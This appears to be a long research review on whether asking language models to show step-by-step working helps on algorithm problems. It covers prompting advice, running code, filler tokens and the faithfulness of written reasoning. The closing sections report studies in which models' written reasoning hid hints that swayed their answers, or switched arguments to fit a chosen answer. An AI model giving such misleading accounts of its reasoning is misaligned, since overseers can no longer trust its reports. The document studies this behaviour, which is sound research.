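The two studies differ in subject and in the models they tested, but they are compatible mainly because the effect of asking for working depends on how often the model already writes it unasked. Suppose writing out the working raises a model's score by 40 points. Asking then adds 36 points for a model that writes it 10% of the time unasked and always when asked, compared with 2 points for a model that already writes it 95% of the time. Sprague and colleagues' comparison, which included checks on the direct replies, is closer to the first case, and the reasoning models on the science questions were much closer to the second.

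In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K problems with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". Kojima and colleagues had earlier found that the phrase added 30 points on this benchmark.

| Model | Problem alone | With the phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8 | 86.1 | +2.3 |
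| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | +14.1 |

One of Llama's replies suggests why it gained more. The problem asks how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill. Llama began with the wrong answer, "16 liters", then worked out the correct answer, 15, and then gave reasons for returning to 16. Pushkin and colleagues put the phrase at the start of the model's reply, which makes it harder for the model to open with an answer. A request in the prompt is a weaker intervention, so it might have helped less.

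They expect that free replies will eventually beat prompts of this kind, but in their own results the phrase still helped all three models. The two smaller gains could be partly chance, because with about 1,300 questions each is less than two standard errors if the conditions are treated as separate samples.

More elaborate prompting did worse. Mathstral scored 83.8% without worked examples from the benchmark and at most 74.2% with them. Pushkin and colleagues report a similar loss for Qwen, to 83.4%, but their full results include a score of 87.6% with four examples when they used a follow-up prompt to get the final answer. Most of the apparent harm to Qwen's score therefore came from the answer format.

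### What the developers advise

The developers' prompting guides are undated, but they can be roughly ordered by the models they cover. The clearest advice against asking for steps is in OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*. OpenAI wrote it for 2025 models such as o3 and o4-mini and has since moved it to its legacy documentation. The guide calls chain-of-thought prompts unnecessary for these models and warns that "think step by step" can sometimes make results worse.

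That advice did not apply to every later model. GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning off by default, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to think or outline its steps before answering. For GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired result and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers the company's newest models, contains no advice for or against asking for steps. Some of its sample prompts tell the model to persist until the whole task is complete and to check that nothing remains. OpenAI has thus kept something like the second half of the usual instruction for algorithm problems, which tells the model to run to the end. But these prompts are for long assignments, such as changing a codebase, where the risk is that the model stops to ask permission.

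Anthropic has moved in the same direction. An older guide from the company recommended step-by-step prompts for anything a person would need to think through, such as complex mathematics. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and so dates from late 2026, prefers general instructions and reports that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. Asking for steps is now a fallback for when the model's built-in thinking is off, and some models may decline to write out their reasoning at all. Even an instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above.

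Google's advice is similar but less specific. Its *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with general instructions that describe the preferred outcome. Tom's Guide quotes Google as warning that Gemini 3 "may over-analyze" complex prompting techniques made for older models. Google's general guide, *Prompt design strategies*, still includes step-by-step tasks among the accepted forms of instruction.

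The developers give no accuracy figures for classical algorithms to support this advice. It is based on their own testing and what they have seen from customers, mostly on other kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, and OpenAI makes an exception for an exact path, which would cover a prompt that requires Dijkstra's algorithm with a particular rule for ties. A user who only wants the shortest route has less reason to prescribe the steps.

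### When extra working lowers accuracy

Under the simple model of step accuracy, showing working can lower accuracy on easy problems. If a run of t steps succeeds only when every step is right, working beats a direct answer when pᵗ, the chance of an error-free run, is greater than the accuracy of direct answers. The five-node search takes 15 removals and neighbour checks. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run is 98.5%, so a language model that gives the right parent list directly 99.5% of the time would lose one percentage point by writing out the search. For the 50-node search, which takes 250 steps, the chance falls to 78%, but direct answers would probably be far less accurate than that. The calculation ignores corrections and harmless mistakes, both of which favour working.

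Hidden reasoning did not help on Shojaee and colleagues' easiest puzzles, and written proofs did worse than direct answers on Tong and colleagues' deepest logic problems. Extra working can therefore do harm when a problem is so easy that the model doesn't need it, or so long that the model can't finish the working.

Reasoning models can also use extra effort badly, which developers call *overthinking*. OpenAI warns that a higher effort setting can reduce the quality of GPT-5.5's output when instructions conflict or the task has weak stopping criteria. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thinks extensively and suggests telling it to choose an approach and commit to it. A classical algorithm has an exact stopping rule, so stating that rule may be more useful than asking for more thought. Telling a model to commit to one method might also prevent the strategic over-exploration that Sun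 and colleagues described, although they did not test such an instruction.

Another drawback of asking a reasoning model for visible steps is that it may have to write out a search it has already run in its hidden reasoning. Hidden and visible tokens can count towards the same output limit, so Anthropic tells developers to leave room for thinking when they set it. On a large graph, the full trace could use up the tokens needed for the answer.

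### Shorter working

A compromise is to ask for brief working. Chain of Draft, a prompting method from 2025, asks the model to limit each step to about five words. This keeps the sequence of steps but removes most of the explanation. The subtitle of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), "Content, Not Length, Matters", summarises the argument for such methods.

Classical algorithms suit short working well because their states are compact. A brief record of the five-node search could give each removed node, followed by the new neighbours it added to the queue:

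> 0: 1, 2
> 1: 3
> 2: none
> 3: 4
> 4: none

These five lines contain everything needed for the answer. The nodes after the colons appear in queue order, and the number before each colon is the parent of the nodes after it. For a connected graph of 50 nodes, the record needs 99 node numbers, while copying the whole parent list after every removal would take 2,500 entries.

Recording only the changes achieves this saving but requires the distant look-ups that Qwen3-8B did badly in Serval's experiment. The record also omits the neighbours that the model rejected, so a reader can't tell whether the model checked an edge or overlooked it.

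Tomlinson and colleagues showed, by setting word limits for GPT-5.2, that the working can be shortened only so far. A fixed limit on the whole reply can work on small graphs and fail on large ones, because it doesn't let the working grow with the problem. Limiting the length of each step instead, as in Chain of Draft, does allow this.

### Where a request can still matter

If a model already works step by step, asking it to do so may change nothing, but the steps can still be useful. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both did far worse on algorithm problems with their reasoning switched off. The view that asking is unnecessary is about prompts, so it is compatible with the view that written steps supply needed computation. To some extent it depends on that view, since developers would have less reason to train models to write long working if the working did not help.

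Asking for steps still helps at least one strong model. On BIG-Bench Hard, which includes a few small algorithms, Qwen4-Max wrote long replies to only 39% of the questions when Ariel and colleagues asked for the answer alone. Asking for steps instead raised its accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 2.7 points on competition mathematics. Those tests date from November 2026, but they cover mathematics, logic and reading rather than textbook algorithms. GTBench covers algorithms, but it is too small to settle the question.

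A user can check with a small sample of replies whether asking a model to show its working would change much. Ariel and colleagues found that counting long replies on 50 mathematics questions predicted almost exactly how models would compare on the full set. For a graph problem, the user could send a few dozen prompts that don't ask for working and count how many replies contain a full run of the algorithm. If nearly all of them do, asking for one can't add much.

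The request matters most when reasoning is off, which is sometimes the default. OpenAI's newest models no longer allow reasoning to be turned off, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still do. These are mostly the faster and cheaper models, which developers are likely to choose for large numbers of routine problems. The request can also help small models that people run on their own computers. Llama 3.1 8B gained 14 points from a single phrase, although it was free to write steps without the phrase.

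Strict output formats can also suppress working. If software accepts only a parent list, a model without hidden reasoning has nowhere to write the queue. Prompt examples that show only answers can have the same effect. In Ariel and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, five such examples reduced the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. The usual remedy is to add a field for working before the answer, as Tomlinson and colleagues did with GPT-5.2.

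Some readers need the steps whether or not they improve accuracy. A student may want to see why node 3 has node 1 as its parent, and a programmer may want to compare each state with the output of a faulty program. Neither can use reasoning that is hidden. Some models decline requests to reveal their reasoning, so asking for the trace as part of the answer, for example "give the queue after each removal", is probably safer than asking the model to show its thoughts.

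## The view that the algorithm should be run as code

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that carry out the algorithm themselves. A user who only wants the answer can instead ask the model to write a program and have a computer run it. For the five-node graph, the program could look like this:

```python
from collections import deque

n, edges = 5, [(0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4)]

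neighbours = [[] for _ in range(n)]
for a, b in edges:
    neighbours[a].append(b)
    neighbours[b].append(a)

parent = [None] * n
parent[0] = 0
queue = deque([0])
while queue:
    node = queue.popleft()
    for other in sorted(neighbours[node]):
        if parent[other] is None:
            parent[other] = node
            queue.append(other)
print(parent)
```

It prints [0, 0, 0, 1, 3]. A computer makes practically no mistakes in a loop like this, even over many repetitions. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would fail about 22% of 250-step searches. The program also stays the same length for a larger graph, apart from the line that lists the edges. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with simulating the computation in words, which takes more tokens as the number of steps grows. Checking ten million numbers takes a few lines of Python but millions of written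 steps. For a student who wants the working, one more line inside the loop would print the queue and the parents after every removal.

### Program-aided language models

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's Codex with solved examples that gave the reasoning as Python code and left out the final answers. Codex wrote its solutions in the same format, and a Python interpreter ran them. This solved 72.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 65.6% for an ordinary chain of thought. When they replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with code and 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the chain of thought was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so most of these failures were arithmetic errors.

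When Codex had to work out the result of its own code without the interpreter, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% for direct answers. But the examples apparently went straight from the code to the answer, so Codex probably didn't write down any of the intermediate values.

Running the code helps only if the model can write it. An older OpenAI model with weak coding skills, text-davinci-001, did better with a chain of thought than with code. Even Codex's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0% when the examples used meaningless variable names and no comments, which was below the 63.1% for a chain of thought in the same comparison. Variable names make no difference to an interpreter, so Codex must have been writing worse programs.

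*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how later researchers let models decide when to use a tool and trained them by reinforcement learning with an interpreter available.

### Separating the code from the computer

Comparing a chain of thought with a program that a computer runs changes two things at once, the form of the steps and who carries them out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated them by adding a route in between:

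- **Language:** the model reasons in ordinary language and gives an answer. The prompt forbids code.
- **Simulation:** the model writes a Python program, then works through it in ordinary language to reach an answer.
- **Execution:** a computer runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

The model carries out the steps in both language and simulation, but the steps take different forms. Simulation and execution use the same program, so any difference between them comes from what runs it.

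The 40 tasks come from three sources: the CLRS benchmark, a collection of NP-hard problems (for which nobody knows a fast exact method), and a set of the researchers' own. They range from arithmetic to graph search, string matching, geometry and sorting. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, for 20,034 comparisons of the three routes. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models from Mistral.

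Accuracy was 17.21% with language, 17.37% with simulation and 48.84% with execution. Writing the steps as code made almost no difference on average (95% confidence interval for the difference between language and simulation: −0.30 to +0.61 points). Having a computer run the code added 31.47 points (interval: 29.20 to 33.71). All six models were most accurate with execution.

The published figures are enough to work out how often simulation and execution agreed. All entries are percentages of the 20,034 comparisons.

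| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution right | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Execution wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

When a program was good enough to produce the right answer, the model still got the wrong answer from it 68% of the time (33.08 out of 48.84). When the program failed, the model rescued the answer only 3% of the time. If c is the share of programs that work, e the share of those that the model simulates wrongly, and r the share of failed programs that it rescues, the advantage of execution is

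c × e − (1 − c) × r = 33.08% − 1.61% = 31.47%.

This could in principle be negative for a model that is weak at Python but good at guessing the answer, though it was well above zero for all six models.

The prompt asked for structured reasoning about the code but did not require a line for each variable change. In earlier tests, GPT-4 did better with stricter prompts that told it to simulate code line by line, so such a prompt might have raised the simulation score.

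### The theoretical argument

Tong, Feng and colleagues also offer a theory of why code should be no worse than language as a way of writing steps. They divide a piece of working into a core, B, which determines the answer, and surface features, U, which do not. For a dynamic programming problem, the core is the rule for filling in the table, the starting values and the entry to report. Variable names and turns of phrase are surface features. They assume that language has all the surface variation of code plus some extra, η, that averages out to zero and carries no information about the answer:

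U(language) = U(code) + η.

Now take any linear predictor that puts weights a on the core and v on the surface features. Its expected squared error is

R = R_core(a) + vᵀΣv,

where Σ describes how much the surface features vary. The core term is the same for both forms. The second term is larger for language by the average of (vᵀη)², which can't be negative. Every such predictor therefore does at least as well with code.

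The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that extra wording, by definition, can't help. The wording can then only be neutral or harmful, and a predictor that ignores surface features altogether (v = 0) does equally well with prose and code. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem would not apply if a model's prose contained something useful that its program lacked, and they describe the theory mainly as a source of intuition.

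They therefore tested the idea on real models. They had each model's programs translated into ordinary language, then gave the translation to the model along with the problem. Accuracy was higher than with the problem alone and not significantly different from accuracy with the model's own prose reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the scores were 39.0% with the problem alone, 52.0% with the translation and 56.5% with its own reasoning. The translation did worse than the model's own reasoning in every variant they tried with Haiku, and the largest gap was 13 points, when the translator saw no examples. Some information may have been lost in the program or in the translation. The near-tie between language and simulation in the main experiment is better evidence, because that comparison doesn't involve a translator.

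### Where the gain came from

The average hides large differences between groups of tasks. The table leaves out two small groups with 36 problems between them.

| Tasks | Problems | Language | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Selection and string matching in linear time | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Scheduling, sorting and convex hulls in n log n time | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
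| Graph, string, sorting and table-filling tasks in n² time | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Table-filling and shortest paths in n³ time | 37 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Group labelled NP-hard | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Arithmetic and the NP-hard group account for about three quarters of the advantage of running the code, weighted by the number of problems. The programs could use standard scientific libraries, including one for integer programming. If a program calls a ready-made solver, the model has no steps to simulate, so some of the gap on the NP-hard group may come from the library.

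None of the 1,224 attempts at the n log n tasks succeeded by any route, which is suspicious because these models can surely write a program that sorts a list. A mismatch between the format of the answers and the format the scorer required seems more likely than 1,224 bad programs. The study therefore provides no usable evidence on convex hulls, and it shows a gain of only 2.5 points for string matching in linear time. The case for code is much better supported on the n² tasks, which include graph algorithms.

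Newer models narrowed the gap. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with language and 54.0% with execution, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% and 77.5%. But these percentages have different denominators, apparently because they exclude outputs that the software could not read; Opus's execution score, for example, is 107 out of 138. If the missing outputs count as wrong, GPT-5.4 still gains from execution (50.0% against 42.6%), while Opus drops from 49.7% to 30.6%. Neither way of counting is quite fair, since a formatting problem in the experiment would not necessarily affect a user, and the size of the benefit for the strongest models remains uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that letting reasoning models write and run code consistently improved their scores on graph problems, most of all on the hardest ones.

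Exact execution doesn't help if the program is wrong. In the three-route study, 70% of failed executions were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% ran out of time. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that an interpreter runs a program as written, so it doesn't catch mistakes in translating the problem into code. For example, the program at the start of this section adds every edge in both directions. Given a map with one-way streets, it would run without an error and return routes that go the wrong way down them.

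### Copying the graph into the program

The program also needs the data, so in the example the model has to copy the edges from the prompt into the third line, and Python will not raise an error if it leaves one out. Length is still a problem, because a model with 99.9% accuracy per edge would copy a graph of 100 edges perfectly about 90% of the time, but one of 1,000 edges only 37% of the time.

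*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* measured this. Its benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks, most of which combine two to four simpler problems. Fifteen models wrote programs under two conditions. In one, the graph was in a file and the prompt gave only its location. In the other, the graph was in the prompt. Models also answered in ordinary language without code. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

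| Nodes | Language | Code, graph in the prompt | Code, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.6 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| 100 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 66.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 43.6 |

The scores in the middle column are generous because the scorer took only the part of the program that solves the problem and supplied it with the correct graph. Accuracy still fell steeply, partly because large graphs did not fit into the model's input, and partly because some models used up their output copying edges and never finished the program.

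When the scorer ran the whole program, including the model's copy of the graph, the average over all sizes fell from 39.0% to 24.5%. Models copied the graph correctly 54.5% of the time on average, with rates from 14.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 88.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A complete program is correct only if both the copied graph and the solver are correct. If copying and solving succeed independently, the chance that both succeed is the product of their chances. OpenAI's o4-mini copied 53.1% of graphs correctly and wrote a correct solver 57.3% of the time, so its predicted score is 30.4%. Its measured score was 32.0%.

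The product is only approximate, because both parts tend to fail on the same large graphs. If a model copied and solved every graph correctly in the smaller half and failed at both tasks on every graph in the larger half, it would score 50% on each task. The product would be 25%, but the true score would be 50%. The published figures also show Gemma 4 scoring 37.8% on the complete program and 36.0% on the solver alone, which would be impossible if both scores covered the same outputs.

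A program that reads the graph from a file avoids the copying. *GraphSkill* (2026) notes that such a program can handle graphs of any size, limited by computing resources instead of the model's input length. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) adds that the same code can solve every problem of one type, so the model needs to write it only once.

Computing time then becomes the limit. At 10,000 nodes, with the graph in a file, 42.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran past the 60 seconds allowed, while only 6.7% finished with a wrong answer. Breadth-first search on a sparse graph of that size takes well under a second, so the timeouts must come from harder tasks or inefficient programs.

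Code may add nothing on small textbook problems. On GraphGym's single classical tasks with 10 nodes, the two best models using code both scored 97.8%, and the two best using ordinary language both scored 98.6%. At 100 nodes, the same two models using code scored 88.5% and 93.5%, while the two using ordinary language scored 49.3% and 72.5%.

### Whether tests should allow code

Some researchers ban code from their tests because it could let a model skip the work they want to test. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* switches tools off because programs for the textbook algorithms are "omnipresent on GitHub", so a model that can run code may need only to recall one. Zhang and colleagues left code out of their main test because it takes over remembering the graph and executing the steps, the abilities they wanted to measure. By contrast, *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic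 Reasoning*, where GPT-4's answers came largely from Python, concedes that this "sounds like cheating" but treats Python as a tool at the model's disposal.

Familiarity with a problem seems to matter about as much when models use code as when they work in ordinary language. GraphGym includes both classical graph problems and less standard ones from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. With code, models averaged 63.4% on the classical problems and 47.4% on the others, a gap of 16.0 points. In ordinary language the gap was 17.2 points. If success with code depended mainly on recall, code should have helped most on the familiar problems. A model that writes out breadth-first search in words has also recalled the algorithm from its training. The comparison is imperfect, since the LeetCode problems may be harder.

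A score with code still measures more than recall, because the model must recognise which algorithm the problem needs, adapt a known program and get the data into it. The score shows how often the model and computer together return the right result, which is what someone with a large graph and an interpreter wants to know. A score without code shows whether the model can execute the procedure itself, which matters to researchers studying how models reason and to users whose software provides no interpreter.

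## Whether the written working produces the answer

When a Python program searches a graph, the queue in its memory determines which node it visits next. A language model can write out a correct queue without using it. Right steps followed by a right answer are compatible with three explanations:

- The model reads its steps back and builds on them, so the steps carry the computation.
- The extra tokens help whatever they contain, because the network gets more passes through its layers and can compute out of sight.
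- The model reaches its answer some other way, such as from memory or from a hint in the prompt, and writes steps that fit it.

### One changed queue entry

A made-up example shows how to tell these apart. Five nodes form a ring, with edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-4 and 3-4, and the task is to search it breadth-first from node 0 and list the parents. A model has written two lines of working:

> Removed 0. Queue: 1, 2. Parents: 0, 0, 0, ?, ?
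>
> Removed 1. Queue: 2, 3. Parents: 0, 0, 0, 1, ?

Node 2 should leave the queue next and become the parent of node 4, so the right answer is [0, 0, 0, 1, 2]. An experimenter now changes the 2 in the second queue to a 3 and lets the model continue. A program resuming from the altered line would remove node 3 next, make it the parent of node 4, and return [0, 0, 0, 1, 3]. This is an error rather than another way of breaking a tie, because it gives node 4 a three-edge path when a two-edge path exists.

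| Explanation | One queue entry changed | Working replaced by dots | Working removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps carry the computation | [0, 0, 0, 1, 3] | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| The extra tokens help by themselves | [0, 0, 0, 1, 2] | accuracy holds | accuracy falls |
| The steps fit an answer reached otherwise | [0, 0, 0, 1, 2] | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |

An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because a model that uses its written steps might restore the missing node 2. The next lines it writes would usually show the repair. A real test would also need larger graphs, since many models can probably solve a five-node problem without written steps.

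Algorithm problems suit this kind of test because a program can continue from the altered state as easily as from the original one, so the experimenter knows in advance which wrong answer to look for. In most other subjects, the experimenter can only count how often the answer changes. Serval's experiment with a running count was a simple version of the test. Qwen3-8B continued from the altered count in all 20 runs, as it would if it computed its answer from the written steps.

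### Cutting and altering the working

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off its working after each sentence and asked for an answer. The working changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

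Researchers also replaced one sentence of the model's working with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the working, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

A model can follow its own steps to a wrong answer, so relying on its working does not always make it more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model's answers depended on its working more than they did on any other set except AQuA, yet its accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues also found that models often relied less on their working when they were larger or when the addition problems were easier, perhaps because they could already answer directly.

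Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran a similar test on 13 newer models. They gave the models the opening steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, either intact or altered, and had them finish the solutions. They tested each kind of alteration on 100 problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the supplied steps | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
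|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 |
| Different units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Steps left out | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant steps added | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

Wrong calculations reduced accuracy the most, mainly in small models. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but rose by one point for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Robustness, meaning accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in model size. This figure is rough because the sizes of the commercial models are estimates. The losses from changed units are also uncertain, because many questions don't specify a unit and some answers marked wrong may have been correct in another unit.

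GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash reacted very differently to errors in the solutions they were given. One altered solution gave the number of buttons as 42 + 14 = 54, which the problem then halves. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received a solution with 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo, redid the subtraction and reached the right total. Its unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the steps. Large models may depend on written steps as much as small models do and write better steps.

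The results for missing steps are hard to interpret for the same reason. The altered solution ended with "Therefore, the answer is:", but a model could still fill in the missing steps before answering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so. The supplied steps also came from the dataset, not from the model being tested, and a model may be more likely to correct a solution it has been given than one it is writing.

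### Dots in place of steps

Replacing the working with dots keeps the extra tokens but removes their content. Lanham and colleagues found that this didn't improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had found earlier. But transformers can learn to use dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model from scratch to decide whether a list of digit pairs contains three whose first digits and second digits each add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them.

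The dots help because the network can do the work in parallel. At each dot, it can add one pair of entries, and the next layer can then check for a third entry that completes the sum. The model learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions with independent steps. Dots cannot replace a long chain of dependent steps, because the number of layers still limits how many steps can run in sequence. Pfau and colleagues give graph connectivity as an example of a problem dots should not make solvable.

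Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2%. It scored 51.0% when the prompt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and 51.2% when the prompt stated the problem five times. With written reasoning, it scored 90.6%. The gain from the added numbers was 5.8 points, about an eighth of the 45.4 points gained from reasoning. Extending the numbers to 3,000 didn't close the gap, as the model scored 50.2%.

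The effect also varied between models. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem, but fell to 31.8% with counting. GPT-4o did not improve with either. The network can process the content of a repeated problem again, so repetition does not test the effect of filler alone.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains from filler on short chains of equations. In one example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are variable names, and the model must find 3da − 79. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 also rose from 61% to 70% on a small string task, in which the model had to identify a city or element and then give the last letter of its name.

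They then examined the networks' internal states at the filler tokens and found the intermediate values there, which in the example would include 81 for da. To check that the networks used these values, they copied the states from one problem into another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases produced the other problem's answer, so the networks were evidently calculating at the filler tokens even though that text had no meaning.

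With filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written working, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computing over filler is more like a direct answer than a derivation.

Extra tokens can help by themselves, at least in some recent models. But the equations need only about four operations, which a large network can fit into its layers. Searching a graph with many levels needs a much longer chain of dependent steps, so dots would probably help less there. None of these experiments tested a graph search.

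### Working that leaves out the real cause

Researchers look for working written to fit an answer by checking whether the argument changes to suit the answer, or omits something known to have influenced it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. It often answered no to the second as well, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

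Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only when the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 points and it leaned towards the same answer on similar questions. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Some of these cases may be less serious, because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. But in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the model switched its argument without changing its facts.

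In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by planting hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's working mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Claude looks almost perfectly faithful in Arcuschin and colleagues' test but mostly unfaithful in Anthropic's, largely because the tests measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often unfaithful working turned up among ordinary questions, while Anthropic measured how often the working disclosed a known influence on the answer.

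The steps a reasoning model shows in its reply are a poorer guide to its answer than its hidden reasoning is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its hidden reasoning, and in 11.8% it did not acknowledge the hint anywhere. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of ordinary prompts instead of adding hints, and also found cases where the working left out important parts of a decision.

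These results apply only weakly to a long graph search. Anthropic's questions were multiple-choice and, as the company points out, not hard enough to require working. A hint can give away the letter of an option, but a prompt for breadth-first search rarely contains anything that would give away the parents of fifty nodes.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can also reach a right answer through steps that don't support it. On a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned off, was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one case with n = 2, which failed, and then ruled out every larger n after what it called "careful examination of the constraints". Its answer, n = 1, was correct. McLeish and colleagues also saw open models reach right answers by wrong steps on textbook algorithms.

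Finding such cases in ordinary prose takes human judgement. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judged the final answer separately from the reasoning and marked the first false statement, even if the model later corrected it. For an algorithm, a program can do this by checking whether the rules allow each step.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did so for A*, a shortest-path method like Dijkstra's. At each step, A* explores the cell with the smallest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. They trained small transformers from scratch to write out an A* search of a maze and then give a path. The checker simulated every step and rejected a trace if, for example, it entered a wall or visited a cell that was not on the list of cells to explore. For one model, they grouped the test mazes by the length of the correct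 trace.

| Length of correct trace, in tokens | Paths correct (%) | Correct paths with a valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

Nearly half of the correct paths in the last row followed an invalid search. But a single bad step makes a whole trace invalid, so some of these searches may have been mostly sound, with an error that did not affect the path.

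Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found the same pattern in generated school mathematics problems. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers had invalid working, but at 23 operations 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). In about half of those 750, the working looked fine on its own and failed only when the checker compared it with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

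Luck may explain many of these answers. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so every answer was a number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would have scored about 15%. At 23 operations, 2,470 of the 4,096 replies did not combine a right answer with valid working. If 15% of those were right by chance, that would be about 370 answers, or about half of the 750. Other invalid steps were harmless. The checker would reject a step that used the wrong quantity even if that quantity had the same value as the right one.

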